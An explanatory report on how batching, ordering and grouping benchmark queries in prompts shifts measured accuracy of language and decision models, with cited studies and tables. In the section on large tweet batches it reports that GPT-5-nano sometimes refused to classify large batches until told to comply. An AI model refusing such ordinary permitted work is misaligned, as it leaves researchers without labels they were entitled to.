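# How the packaging of queries changes measured model accuracy

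## What packaging is and how it can reach an answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. A query is one benchmark item that the model must answer. Packaging is everything about how an evaluator assembles queries into prompts, apart from the queries themselves. For example, the evaluator might send each query in a fresh request, or put fifty into one request and ask for fifty answers. The evaluator might also put other material from the same dataset before the queries.

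Evaluators do not always treat these decisions as part of the measurement. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists batch size and image order among the "commonly overlooked" choices that substantially affect accuracy.

### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. Models that accept images convert each image into tokens too. The prompt is the whole input the model receives before it starts responding, and the context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle at once. Small context windows once ruled out large batches of images. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had a window of 2,048 tokens. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o, which had a window of 128,000 tokens, and Google's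 Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had one of up to a million.

The model writes its response one token at a time. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. At a temperature of zero, a common setting in benchmark runs, the software always picks the most probable token. Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, write the probability of a whole sequence as a product in which each token depends on the ones before it. Spelled out, with the vertical bar meaning "given", that is:

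`p(t_1, …, t_L) = p(t_1) × p(t_2 | t_1) × … × p(t_L | t_1, …, t_(L-1))`

Packaging affects an answer mainly by changing the tokens that come before it, including any the model has already written in the same response. Tokens that come after the answer have no effect on it.

In-context learning occurs when examples in the prompt change a model's answers without changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training). A demonstration is an example given in the prompt with an answer. A zero-shot prompt contains no correctly labelled demonstrations.

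Most scores in this report are accuracies, the share of queries a model gets right. Differences between accuracies are given in percentage points, so a rise from 60% to 66% is six points, though it means 10% more correct answers. In one of Jiang and colleagues' test sets, which has 270 wildlife photographs, six points is about sixteen photographs.

### One photograph, four prompts

An example query asks which of nine species is in a picture from a camera trap, a camera that animals trigger by walking past it. The four packages for it below are simplified from those in Jiang and colleagues' 2024 image experiment.

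```
Alone
    [photo] Which animal is this? Choose from: bobcat, coyote, …

With other queries
    [photo 1] Question 1: which animal is this? Choose from: …
    [photo 2] Question 2: which animal is this? Choose from: …
    [photo 3] Question 3: which animal is this? Choose from: …
    Answer every question in order and number your answers.

After unlabelled images
    [photo A] [photo B]
    These photos come from the same dataset.
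    [photo] Which animal is this? Choose from: …

After images with the model's own predicted labels
    [photo A] Which animal is this? Choose from: …   Answer: coyote
    [photo B] Which animal is this? Choose from: …   Answer: bobcat
    [photo] Which animal is this? Choose from: …
```

Here `x` is the query, a photograph with its question, and `y` is everything the model writes in answer. When the query is alone, the model draws its answer from `p(y | x)`. The general instructions also belong after the bar but are usually left out. The single-query baseline is accuracy under this package, with a fresh prompt for each query.

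In the second package, batching, the evaluator puts several queries into one prompt and asks for all the answers in one response. The batch size, `b`, is the number of queries in the prompt, here three. The model's answer about photo 2 now also depends on photos 1 and 3, and on the answer it has just given about photo 1.

In the third package, photos A and B come without questions or answers. They are unlabelled context, extra inputs from the same task. With `m` such images, `u_1` to `u_m`, the model draws its answer from `p(y | u_1, …, u_m, x)`. The model still sees the other animals, as in a batch, but it gives only one answer and has no numbering to track.

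The last package takes two rounds. The evaluator first asks about each extra image alone and records the model's prediction, `ŷ`. Then the evaluator puts the images and predictions before the query, as if they were demonstrations, and the model draws its answer from `p(y | u_1, ŷ_1, …, u_m, ŷ_m, x)`. These self-generated labels can be wrong. If the model mistook a bobcat in photo A for a coyote, the final prompt labels that bobcat "coyote". But each label comes from a separate prompt, so a mistake about photo A can't affect the label for photo B, as it could in a batch.

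None of the four prompts contains a label that the evaluator knows to be correct, so all four count as zero-shot. A reader therefore cannot tell from the column heading "zero-shot accuracy" which prompt produced the number.

### Questions first, or one at a time

Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023), in *Batch Prompting*, introduced batching with all the questions first and all the answers after them. They tagged the questions Q[1], Q[2] and so on, and the answers A[1], A[2], to help the model match one to the other and to make the response easier for software to split up. In this layout the model draws answer `i` from

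`p(y_i | x_1, …, x_b, y_1, …, y_(i-1))`

They wanted to reduce cost. Putting b queries in each call reduces the number of calls for a test set of N queries from N to N/b, and the queries in a batch share one copy of any demonstrations. By their simplified count, when six queries share twelve demonstrations, the fraction of tokens that goes to new answers rises from one in thirteen to one in three.

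In the formula, the number of earlier answers that an answer depends on varies with its position. The first and last answers both depend on every question, but the first depends on no earlier answers and the last depends on `b - 1` of them. A batch of fifty therefore tests the model under fifty slightly different conditions, and the accuracy over the whole batch is an average across them.

Most current language models process a prompt from left to right, so a model can use photo 1 when processing photo 3, but not the reverse. *Decompose, Compare, and Decide* (2026) provides some evidence that such ordering matters. It moved a query image from after a set of labelled example images to before them. Accuracy was substantially better with the query first when the labels were anonymous, but the usual order did best on average when the labels were meaningful class names. The paper suggests left-to-right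 processing as a plausible cause but does not test it.

In the alternating layout, the model answers each question before the next one enters the context:

`p(y_i | x_1, y_1, …, x_(i-1), y_(i-1), x_i)`

Later questions do not appear in this expression, so they cannot affect the answer. The first answer comes from `p(y_1 | x_1)`, as in the single-query baseline, provided the instructions are the same. Gadetsky and colleagues multiply these terms to score a whole set of answers jointly. They also average over different question orders, reasoning that the correct answer to a question should not depend on its position.

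An evaluator can produce the alternating layout by asking the questions one after another in a single conversation. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) call this "sequential" presentation in *QSTN*, a software package for giving questionnaires to language models. They call the questions-first batch a "battery" and use "single-item" for asking each question in a new context. They measured how closely responses matched those of human survey respondents, not accuracy, but their costs for a sixteen-question survey show why evaluators rarely choose a layout on accuracy alone.

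| Presentation | Other questions in the context | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-item | None | 16 | 4,288 | 288 |
| Battery | All of them | 1 | 723 | 142 |
| Sequential | Earlier ones, with their answers | 16 | 8,216 | 288 |

*Auto-Demo Prompting* (Feng, Hong and Zhang, 2024) uses a hybrid format. The prompt lists every question first, as in an ordinary batch, but the model has to repeat each question before answering it. By the time it reaches question `i`, the context holds all `b` questions, plus each earlier question repeated with its answer directly after it. These question-answer pairs look much like demonstrations.

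### Batching on the server

"Batch" also has another meaning in this field. Companies that run language models process many requests on the same chips at once because that is faster. *LLM-42* (2026) describes the standard technique, dynamic batching, in which the same request may share the hardware with different requests each time someone sends it. Each request keeps its own context, so the model still draws the answer from `p(y | x)` no matter how many other requests run alongside it.

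Rounding differences do get through. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. The programs that run on the chips divide up their additions differently depending on how many requests they are handling. When the company sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero to a large Qwen3 model, it got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With programs that add in the same order however many requests they are handling, all 1,000 responses matched.

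The effect is small for short answers. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) changed only the server's batch size for three small open models. The first generated token changed in 2.1% of cases when the models ran in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, and in none in 32-bit. The noise had no systematic direction, so there is little reason to expect it to consistently raise or lower accuracy.

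Accuracy can vary more with long reasoning, because one changed token near the start can change everything after it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition under twelve hardware configurations. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the twelve was about nine percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit. The bfloat16 figure overstates the effect of server batching alone, since the type and number of chips also varied, and AIME 2024 has only thirty problems, so a single answer is worth more than three points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point. Still, an evaluator who finds a gap of a few points between two packages on a small reasoning benchmark should first measure how much the baseline varies when the prompt stays the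 same.

Requests on a server affect each other's computation only through rounding, with one exception. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many internal sub-networks, which can have limited capacity. When they do, *DiFR* (2025) explains, the sub-networks a token uses can depend on which other requests the server is processing. The text of those requests still never enters the token's context.

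### Ability, information or task

Suppose that accuracy on the wildlife photographs rises from 60% to 66% when an evaluator switches from single queries to batches. The model's weights are the same in both runs. One reading is that the first score understated the model's ability. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show what it can do, and a weak effort gives a score below its ability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, lists careful prompting, access to tools and choosing the best of several responses among the techniques. It warns that without them evaluators may significantly underestimate a model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also says that elicitation effort can substantially shift the measured capability of the same model on the same benchmark.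 On this reading, the model could already tell a bobcat from a coyote, but the single-query prompt failed to elicit that ability.

But the other photographs in the batch also carry information. They might show that the pictures are mostly grainy night shots, or that the animal is often half out of the frame. They can even reveal how the evaluator built the test. Jiang and colleagues sampled their classification sets so that every class was equally common, which a model might infer from fifty photographs but not from one. A ranger with a single picture from a real forest can't give the model any of this information. The six extra points would be real, but they would depend on the model seeing a sample of the dataset.

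Batching may also change the task, because the model has to keep its place, number each answer correctly and stop at the right point. *UNICBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can count things, puts all the questions about a document into one prompt for speed and instructs the model to return exactly as many numeric answers as there are questions. A model could count every object in the document correctly and still lose marks for returning nineteen answers to twenty questions. A parse failure occurs when no answer to a given query can be found in the response, and many evaluators, including Jiang and colleagues, count it as a wrong answer.

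An evaluator cannot tell from a changed score alone whether the model's ability changed, the packaging added information or the task changed, partly because one effect can raise the score while another lowers it. If the extra photographs add five points and muddled numbering removes four, the evaluator sees a gain of one.

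## Choosing how many queries to put in one prompt

Cheng and colleagues tested whether batching, which made their prompts cheaper, would also reduce accuracy. They used ten datasets and Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on code. Accuracy rose on four datasets and fell on six. It rose from 55.7% to 58.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and fell from 46.1% to 42.1% on AQuA, a multiple-choice arithmetic test. Across all ten datasets, accuracy fell by an average of about one percentage point.

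These numbers somewhat overstate the benefit of batching, because the team reported the best-performing batch size for each dataset, and the best of several noisy scores is likely to have benefited from chance. They also used only 300 of the GSM8K problems, so the three-point gain amounts to nine problems. When they varied the batch size on five datasets, accuracy usually fell as batches grew, and on four of them it dropped markedly at six queries.

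The main runs also had the model write out its reasoning before each answer. When Codex answered directly, batching lowered accuracy on all four datasets the team tried. These included GSM8K, where batching had raised accuracy in the main runs but now lowered it from 21.3% to 17.3%. Batching also lowered accuracy more when inputs were long. With one table question per prompt, Codex did best when the prompt included three rows of each table as well as the column names and types, but that version also lost the most accuracy as the batch grew.

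### Larger batches and the position of a query

In *BatchPrompt*, Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues (2024) tested batches much larger than six. GPT-4 answered 320 yes/no questions from the BoolQ dataset, each with a passage to read. It got 90.6% right one at a time, 89.1% in batches of 16, 87.8% at 32 and 72.8% at 64. The older GPT-3.5 had already lost nine percentage points at 16.

The size of the loss depended heavily on the dataset. With a prompt that also asked how confident the model was, GPT-4's accuracy in batches of 64 fell by about one point on spotting duplicate questions (roughly 47 input tokens per query), 12 points on judging whether one text follows from another (84 tokens), and 16 points on BoolQ (160 tokens). Three datasets can't establish a rule, but the larger losses at higher token counts per query fit what Cheng and colleagues saw with tables.

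Lin and colleagues also rotated each batch so that every question appeared in every position. Accuracy varied widely between positions, even though each position had the same questions. To correct for this, they send the same batch several times in different orders and take a majority vote on each question. Nine rounds of voting raised accuracy on BoolQ at batch size 64 from 72.8% to 86.3%.

They then added a way to stop early. The model marks each answer as confident or not, and a question leaves the batch once it has received the same confident answer twice in a row. This version reached 89.1% in seven rounds. They point out that some of that recovery may come from smaller batches, because the hard questions share later prompts with fewer others. Voting is a sensible way to recover accuracy, but a score after seven rounds doesn't measure how well the model answers 64 questions at once.

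Position in the prompt affects some models more than others. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025) tested how models score the relevance of passages to a search. GPT-4o gave passages in a whole list scores close to those it gave them individually. Sonnet and Nova Pro typically scored passages far lower in the list than individually, except at the very front.

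### Labels for texts, or texts for labels

The form of the answer can affect accuracy more than the number of queries does. In *Exploring Limitations of LLM Capabilities with Multi-Problem Evaluation*, Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2025) tested seven models on six classification datasets, with no worked examples in the prompts. The models averaged 75.5% accuracy with one text per prompt and 72.3% with three to 100.

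The team then used the same texts but had the models list the numbers of the texts in each class, for example "positive: 1, 4, 5; negative: 2, 3", instead of labeling each text in turn. Both forms carry the same information, but accuracy was 12.1 points lower than in ordinary batches when the models listed every class in one response, and 32.0 points lower when each class had a separate prompt. With separate prompts, the models more often put a text in two classes or in none.

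A control replaced each news text with its correct label, so that the model only had to find the lines that said, for instance, "sports". Three of the seven models scored at or near 100%, which showed that listing numbers was not the obstacle by itself. Asking the models to classify the texts first and list the numbers afterwards helped only a little.

The experiment seems too weak to support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the models lack true understanding of the problems. To list the positive texts, a model has to classify every text before writing any labels, whereas in an ordinary batch it classifies one text at a time. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who asks for lists of indices will get a lower score from the same model on the same texts.

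*Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once* (Wang, Kodner and Rambow, 2024), a longer version of the study, also looked for position effects in ordinary batches and found errors spread fairly evenly from first to last. This conflicts with the BatchPrompt result, though the two teams used mostly different models and datasets and measured position differently.

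### From one tweet to a thousand

Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, ran a much wider test, using eight commercial models and batch sizes of 1, 5, 10, 25, 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 tweets. The 3,962 tweets were about content moderation, and trained research assistants had labelled them. Each prompt asked about one variable, such as whether each tweet was relevant, and included two demonstrations per class.

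Six of the eight models stayed within two points of their single-query baseline up to batches of 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 1.1 points at any size, and the Google and Alibaba models lost three or four points at batches of 1,000. The other two models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, lost between 27 and 36 points at batches of 250 and above. Both reason before answering, and both produced many parse failures at those sizes. No other model had a parse failure rate above 1.5% at any size. GPT-5-nano also sometimes refused to classify large batches until the team added an instruction telling it to comply.

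The four variables behaved differently:

| Variable | Tweets | Classes | Prompts at b = 1,000 | Effect of large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3,179 | 2 | 4 | Most models lost 5–9 points by 1,000 |
| Problem or solution | 1,500 | 3 | 2 | Losses of 2–5 points |
| Stance | 783 | 3 | 1 | No clear pattern |
| Topic | 611 | 6 | 1 | Accuracy rose for several models |

The rise in topic scores is the most interesting result, but also one of the least secure. Pipal and colleagues suggest that the other tweets in a prompt help a model calibrate the boundaries between categories. But at the largest setting, one prompt held all 611 tweets, so each model's score came from a single response. The team shuffled the tweets once, ran each condition once and used the same order for every model. If that order was helpful, it could have raised several models' scores together.

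They also tested whether longer prompts or extra tasks lower accuracy. With 25 tweets per prompt, they asked for 25 variables about each tweet instead of one. Seven models lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points, and GPT-5-nano lost 15.5. A control prompt asked for only four variables but was padded with background text on content moderation to match the length of the 25-variable prompt, about 5,700 tokens before the tweets. All eight models did as well on it as on the ordinary four-variable prompt of about 2,300 tokens, so the loss came from the additional variables, not the additional length.

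That control doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of tweets, which stayed at 25 throughout. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) comes closer to separating them. It reports that performance fell slightly at around 20 to 100 items and collapsed at larger counts, and that the number of items mattered more than the length of the context. Its tasks required one combined answer, such as the overall sentiment of a set of reviews, so its thresholds may not apply to a batch in which each item needs its own answer.

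### No size is safe for every model

A limit of 100 queries per prompt would have been far too high for the three open Qwen3 models tested in *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (Xu, Zhao and Xie, 2026). The models had 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters and were given prompts containing 1 to 64 queries. Accuracy held up with fewer than 16 queries per prompt when the models sorted news articles by topic, and with fewer than 8 on GSM8K. It then dropped sharply, most of all for the smallest model, which began to produce repetitive or malformed output above 50 queries.

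Sorting news by topic is not obviously harder than sorting tweets, so differences between the models probably account for much of the difference in the batch size at which accuracy broke down. An evaluator who gives every model the same batch size may be testing some of them well past their limit.

One query per prompt is not always the best choice either. In *Navigating the Prompt Space*, Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the titles of US congressional bills into policy topics. They combined five batch sizes with eight versions of the instructions. In more than half of these configurations, a single title per prompt did not give the best score.

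This result shows that single titles had no consistent advantage, but it is weaker evidence for batching than it seems. If all five sizes were equally good, one of the other four would still come out best four times out of five by chance. Performance fell clearly at 1,000 titles, especially for GPT-4o.

Gunes and colleagues also tested Gemini on a second task, detecting emotion in survey answers. Its score varied a lot with the instructions when each prompt contained one answer, but relatively little with larger batches. Perhaps the other answers in a batch made up for what the shorter instructions left out.

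*SCBO* (2026) reports a more consistent gain. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash predicted answers to the World Values Survey, accuracy rose with batch size up to about 8 to 16 queries, then levelled off or dipped slightly. It was higher at every batch size than with single queries. The method groups related queries, so the gain doesn't come from batch size alone.

### What to do with missing answers

A batch can leave some queries unanswered, and the score then depends on whether they stay in the denominator. If a model gets `c` of `N` queries right and gives no usable answer to `f`, there are two accuracies to choose from:

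```
Over all queries         c / N
Over answered queries    c / (N - f)
```

The first equals the second multiplied by the share of queries answered. With few failures the two are almost the same.

In *Best of Both Worlds*, Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026) at Walmart used GPT-3.5 to sort about 10,000 survey responses into 16 topics. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of responses given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of responses deserving a label that get it). As the batch size rose from 10 to 50, F1 stayed at 82% or 83%, and they saw no significant change in performance, but the failure rate rose from 2.9% to 41.5%.

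The paper defines a failure as a case where the model gave no prediction, but doesn't specify how failures enter F1. If the 41.5% of responses with no prediction counted as misses, overall recall could be at most 58.5%, and F1 could be at most about 74% even with perfect precision. So the reported 83% almost certainly leaves the failures out, unless the team filled them in some other way, such as by asking again.

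The last two columns below are estimates. They assume the failures were left out and treat F1 as if it were accuracy on the answered responses.

| Batch size | Reported F1 | Failures | Correct, out of all responses | Cost per 10,000 usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 2.9% | 80% | $7.20 |
| 20 | 82% | 3.8% | 79% | $5.00 |
| 30 | 82% | 6.3% | 77% | $4.40 |
| 40 | 82% | 8.0% | 75% | $4.00 |
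| 50 | 83% | 41.5% | 49% | $5.80 |

In the run with the best F1, fewer than half of the responses are correct. That run is also the cheapest in total, at $3.40, but it costs more per usable answer than batches of 20.

A missing answer is as useless as a wrong one to someone who needs the labels. But if the goal is to find out whether the model *can* classify the texts, counting missing answers as wrong confuses formatting failures with classification errors. Excluding them is also misleading if answers are missing more often for hard texts than for easy ones. At batch size 50, accuracy could have been anywhere from 49% to 90% if the model had answered every query, depending on how many of the missing answers would have been right. With a range that wide, the evaluator should rerun the test with smaller batches.

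Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, ran five models on a laptop over 34 political science tasks and compared ten items per prompt with one. Counting failures against the model made little difference to the average results. With ten items, each model's average F1 changed by between −0.023 and +0.010 on usable outputs alone, and by between −0.025 and +0.010 with failures counted.

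The averages hide very high failure rates for a few combinations of model and task. Hilbig counts a response as unusable if software can't parse it, if it has the wrong structure, or if it uses a label outside the permitted set. Gemma 4 26B gave unusable responses for 72% of items on one task, and Qwen3-30B-A3B did so for 51% on another. In a separate check, OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5 failed on 68% of items on the same task as Qwen. With one item per prompt, only 0.064% of outputs across the whole study were unusable. An evaluator should therefore check failure rates for each model and task separately.

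### Running a sweep

The practical way to choose a batch size is to try several on a labelled sample, starting with one query per prompt. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* did this to test whether models could pick out the studies that belong in a medical review. The researchers kept 790 records in one random order throughout. They raised the batch size in steps from 1 to 790, stopping if a model no longer returned a coherent response or the request timed out, and ran every setting ten times. The repeats show how much the score varies between identical runs but not how it would change with a different shuffle, so an evaluator should also repeat at least a few sizes in a new order.

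Parse failures belong on the same plot as accuracy over all queries. If accuracy falls as parse failures rise, the model may still be classifying well and only failing to follow the output format. But a model can also make many errors in output that parses correctly. *Scaling the Prompt* reports that, in the same experiment, GPT-5 mini found 88% of the eligible studies at a batch size of 200 and 48% at 400, but didn't fail outright until 790.

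Accuracy can also fall without parse failures when answers are matched to the wrong questions. Lin and colleagues found that when they didn't number the inputs, GPT models would skip some, returning perhaps 15 answers for 16 questions. Suppose the model skips question 5 and the software matches answers to questions by order alone. The software then scores the answer to question 6 as the answer to question 5, and every later answer is also off by one. On a balanced yes/no test, about half of the shifted answers will be right by chance, so the score drops without any obvious sign of an error.

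Counting the answers catches this, unless the model has also repeated one. Another check is to score the later part of a batch against the answer key shifted by one place. If accuracy jumps, the answers are misaligned.

It is better to prevent the problem by giving each query an identifier that the model must copy into its answer. *PromptPack* (Koralewski, Barlier and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system for tagging advertisements. The system discards any answer whose identifier is missing, duplicated or out of range, and retries failed items one at a time. A benchmark evaluator should report how many queries were retried, because retries mean the final score mixes batched and single-query answers.

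Many answers can change while the total stays the same. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) compared screening papers one at a time with screening them in batches of 20, across five literature reviews. Batching changed between 5.6% and 26.7% of the decisions made by Llama 3.3 70B.

In one review of 2,048 papers, batching raised the model's F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall, from 0.37 to 0.46. But accuracy fell by 2.7 points, because 85 decisions went from right to wrong and only 29 from wrong to right. The model was including more papers, which tends to raise F2 when few papers are eligible. In the one review where about half the papers were eligible, the model included far fewer with batching.

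Counting changes in each direction also helps show how large the sample has to be. If batching changes 30 out of 300 answers, and each change is equally likely to be for better or worse, the net effect has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points (√30 ÷ 300), so a two-point loss would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 3,000 queries and the same rate of change, the standard deviation is about 0.6 points. Both estimates are probably too low because decisions that share a prompt may be correlated, as Hida and colleagues note.

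There is usually little reason to push the size to its limit. If a fraction `s` of the single-query cost goes on instructions that a batch can share, the cost per query falls to

`(1 - s) + s / b`

of what it was. In the news task from Xu and colleagues, `s` was about 0.595. A batch of 16 brings the cost down to 44% of the original and a batch of 64 to 41%, assuming the output stays the same length. Those last three points of savings come at sizes where the Qwen3 models had already lost much of their accuracy.

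An evaluator can therefore use the largest batch size at which neither accuracy nor parse failures have changed by more than they vary between repeated runs, or a smaller one if the savings have levelled off. The reported score should come from queries that were not used to choose the size. Otherwise it has the same flaw as the ten-dataset results from 2023, which gave each dataset's score at the batch size that did best on that dataset.

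## Choosing which queries share a prompt, and in what order

Two batches of the same size can give very different scores. Kisel and colleagues varied the size and composition of batches on ImageNet, a large set of photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. Each prompt listed all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the model had to pick one for each photograph. Increasing the batch from one photograph to ten changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. Filling each batch of ten with photographs of a single class, instead of a random mix, changed it by about ten percentage points.

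### One, five or ten photographs

The test of batch size used 625 photographs, each from a different class.

| Model | b = 1 | b = 5 | b = 10 | Answers not on the list, b = 1 | Answers not on the list, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.9% | 74.4% | 74.2% | 23 | 23 |
| Qwen3-VL | 65.0% | 63.5% | 64.2% | 28 | 61 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6% | 34.9% | 27.2% | 168 | 258 |

With ten photographs per prompt instead of one, GPT-4o gave two more correct answers and Qwen3-VL gave five fewer. LLaVA-OneVision gave 96 fewer, a drop of more than a third.

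The team scored any answer not on the list as wrong. In batches of ten, LLaVA-OneVision gave 90 more out-of-list answers and lost 96 correct ones. The out-of-list answers don't explain the whole loss, because its accuracy on the remaining answers also fell, from 58% to 46%. Qwen3-VL's out-of-list answers more than doubled, but its accuracy on the rest rose from 68% to 71%, so its overall accuracy barely changed.

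Kisel and colleagues also compared LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on the first, fifth and tenth photographs in the batches of ten with its accuracy on the same photographs shown alone. Its accuracy in the batches was lower by 11 points on the first photographs, 24 on the fifth and 19 on the tenth.

Measuring the effect of position requires a comparison with single queries, because the queries at one position may happen to be harder than those at another. In batches of ten, LLaVA-OneVision got 32% of the fifth photographs right and only 18% of the tenth, but the tenth photographs were also harder. When the model saw each photograph alone, it got 56% of the fifth right and 37% of the tenth.

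The loss on the first photographs can't come from earlier answers, because the model hadn't written any. If the loss is real, something about the longer prompt must have caused it. But each group had only 62 or 63 photographs, so the 11-point loss amounts to seven photographs. GPT-4o gained ten points, or six photographs, on the tenth photographs, and that seems more likely to be chance than an effect of coming last in the batch.

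### Ten photographs of the same thing

The composition test used 6,250 photographs, ten from each of 625 classes, in batches of ten. The team scored the answers against both ImageNet's original labels and corrected ones.

| Model | Labels | Random mix | One class per batch | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Original | 63.5% | 77.0% | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | Corrected | 70.8% | 78.2% | 7.4 |
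| GPT-4o | Original | 75.8% | 86.0% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | Corrected | 80.8% | 84.6% | 3.8 |

In the one-class batches, the models frequently gave every photograph the same label. Suppose a model, shown each photograph alone, recognises seven of ten suspension bridges and mistakes the others for a pier, a viaduct and a steel arch bridge. If all ten share a prompt and the model labels them all "suspension bridge", it gets ten out of ten. A model can get the three difficult photographs right by exploiting the fact that all ten labels agree, without recognising those photographs any better.

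Repetition can also lower the score. If the model answers "viaduct" every time, all ten answers are wrong, including the seven it would otherwise have got right. This is probably one reason the one-class scores stayed well below 100%.

It also makes the score less precise than one based on 6,250 independent answers. If a model always repeated its label, the test would contain only 625 independent answers, and the standard error of a 77% score would be about 1.7 points instead of 0.5.

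The gains are smaller on the corrected labels, for which trained annotators listed every ImageNet class they could find in each photograph. One photograph has the original label "breakwater", but the annotators found an albatross and a mountain in it. A model that has just seen nine breakwaters may well answer "breakwater" again, which counts as correct under the original labels. GPT-4o scored five points higher on the corrected labels than on the originals with random batches, but 1.4 points lower with one-class batches. Some of the apparent improvement therefore came from reproducing the dataset's mistakes.

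An evaluator can easily build one-class batches by accident. Image datasets often have one folder per class, so a script that reads the files in alphabetical order and takes ten at a time will put a single class in most prompts. Text datasets have the same problem if they list all the positive examples before the negative ones. The order of the examples makes no difference when each query has its own prompt, so a sorted dataset can go unnoticed until someone starts batching queries.

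Perfectly balanced batches also reveal information about the answers. If every batch of nine wildlife photographs contains one of each species, a model could work out the last answer by elimination. A plain random shuffle avoids both problems.

### Models that answer without writing

Queries can also affect each other when their answers have no reason to match. Two audits from November 2026 measured this interference in decision models, a new kind of language model that returns probabilities instead of text. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer whose parcel arrived damaged. The model is given the details and four options, and asked what the support agent should do next. It returns 0.64 for a refund, 0.21 for a replacement, 0.11 for escalating the case and 0.04 for asking for more information. This takes one pass through the network, rather than one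 for each token of an answer.

Decision models are meant for jobs such as sorting support requests, moderating content and approving the actions of AI agents. These jobs often involve several questions about one text, and most decision models share an interface that lets a user send all the questions in one request. The official documentation encourages this because it saves processing.

Interference is easier to study in decision models than in models that write out their answers, because a decision model's answer to one question can't depend on text it wrote for another. The models in both audits also gave identical output for identical requests, so if an answer changes when the other questions change, random variation isn't the cause.

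In *JevBench*, Feng (2026) ran five tests of batch independence on 21 openly released models. Each case was a short text with 8 to 12 questions. A model passed a test if at most 0.05 of the probability moved between the possible answers. For example, a model would fail if its probabilities for three answers changed from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.62, 0.24 and 0.14, because 0.08 moved.

Nineteen models passed every test. The table gives the number of tests, out of 24, that the other two passed.

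| Check | OpenThai-SystemOne | Bespoke-Nimble-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask one question alone | 20 | 21 |
| Reverse the order of the questions | 3 | 1 |
| Ask the same question twice in one request | 16 | 24 |
| Replace the other questions | 22 | 22 |
| Send only the first 2, 5 or 10 questions | 24 | 14 |

The two models fail in different ways because they process the questions differently. OpenThai-SystemOne processes the text and all the questions as one sequence, from left to right, so each answer can depend on earlier questions but not later ones. Removing questions from the end therefore doesn't change the remaining answers. But when a question appears twice, the second copy, which comes after the first, often gets a different answer.

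Bespoke-Nimble-9B uses a separate prompt for each question, but that prompt also lists all the other questions and their options. Every answer can therefore depend on the whole list, including questions that come later. When a question is repeated, both copies get the same answer because their prompts are almost identical. In the worst case, reversing the order of the questions moved more than 0.9 of the probability between answers.

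The results for reversed order look worse than they are because a reversal test covers all 8 to 12 questions and fails if any one answer changes too much, while the test of asking a question alone covers only that one. Even if each answer had an 88% chance of staying within the limit, all ten answers in a batch would do so only about 28% of the time. So the fact that Bespoke-Nimble-9B passed only one reversal test doesn't mean that reversal changed nearly all of its answers.

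GLiDE rules out this kind of interference by turning each question into its own sequence, with its own copy of the text. The hardware processes the sequences in parallel, and as in server batching, they never enter each other's context. One drawback is that the model has to process the text again for every question. Another is that GLiDE can't ensure the answers are consistent with each other. Allahyar and colleagues note that if exactly one of several warnings must be true, the user has to enforce that afterwards or ask about all the warnings in one question.

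### Related questions and irrelevant ones

In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) compared answers to a multiple-choice question and a yes/no question about the same text, asked separately and then together. The test covered 900 texts and seven decision models. For four of the models, asking the questions together changed at most 0.4% of the answers to either question. It changed 15.2% of Nimble-9B's multiple-choice answers, 9.2% of Clef-Flash-9B's yes/no answers, and 13.7% of Clef-27B's yes/no answers.

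Nimble-9B is the same model that failed Feng's checks. The audits ran it with different server software, so a fault in one server is an unlikely explanation.

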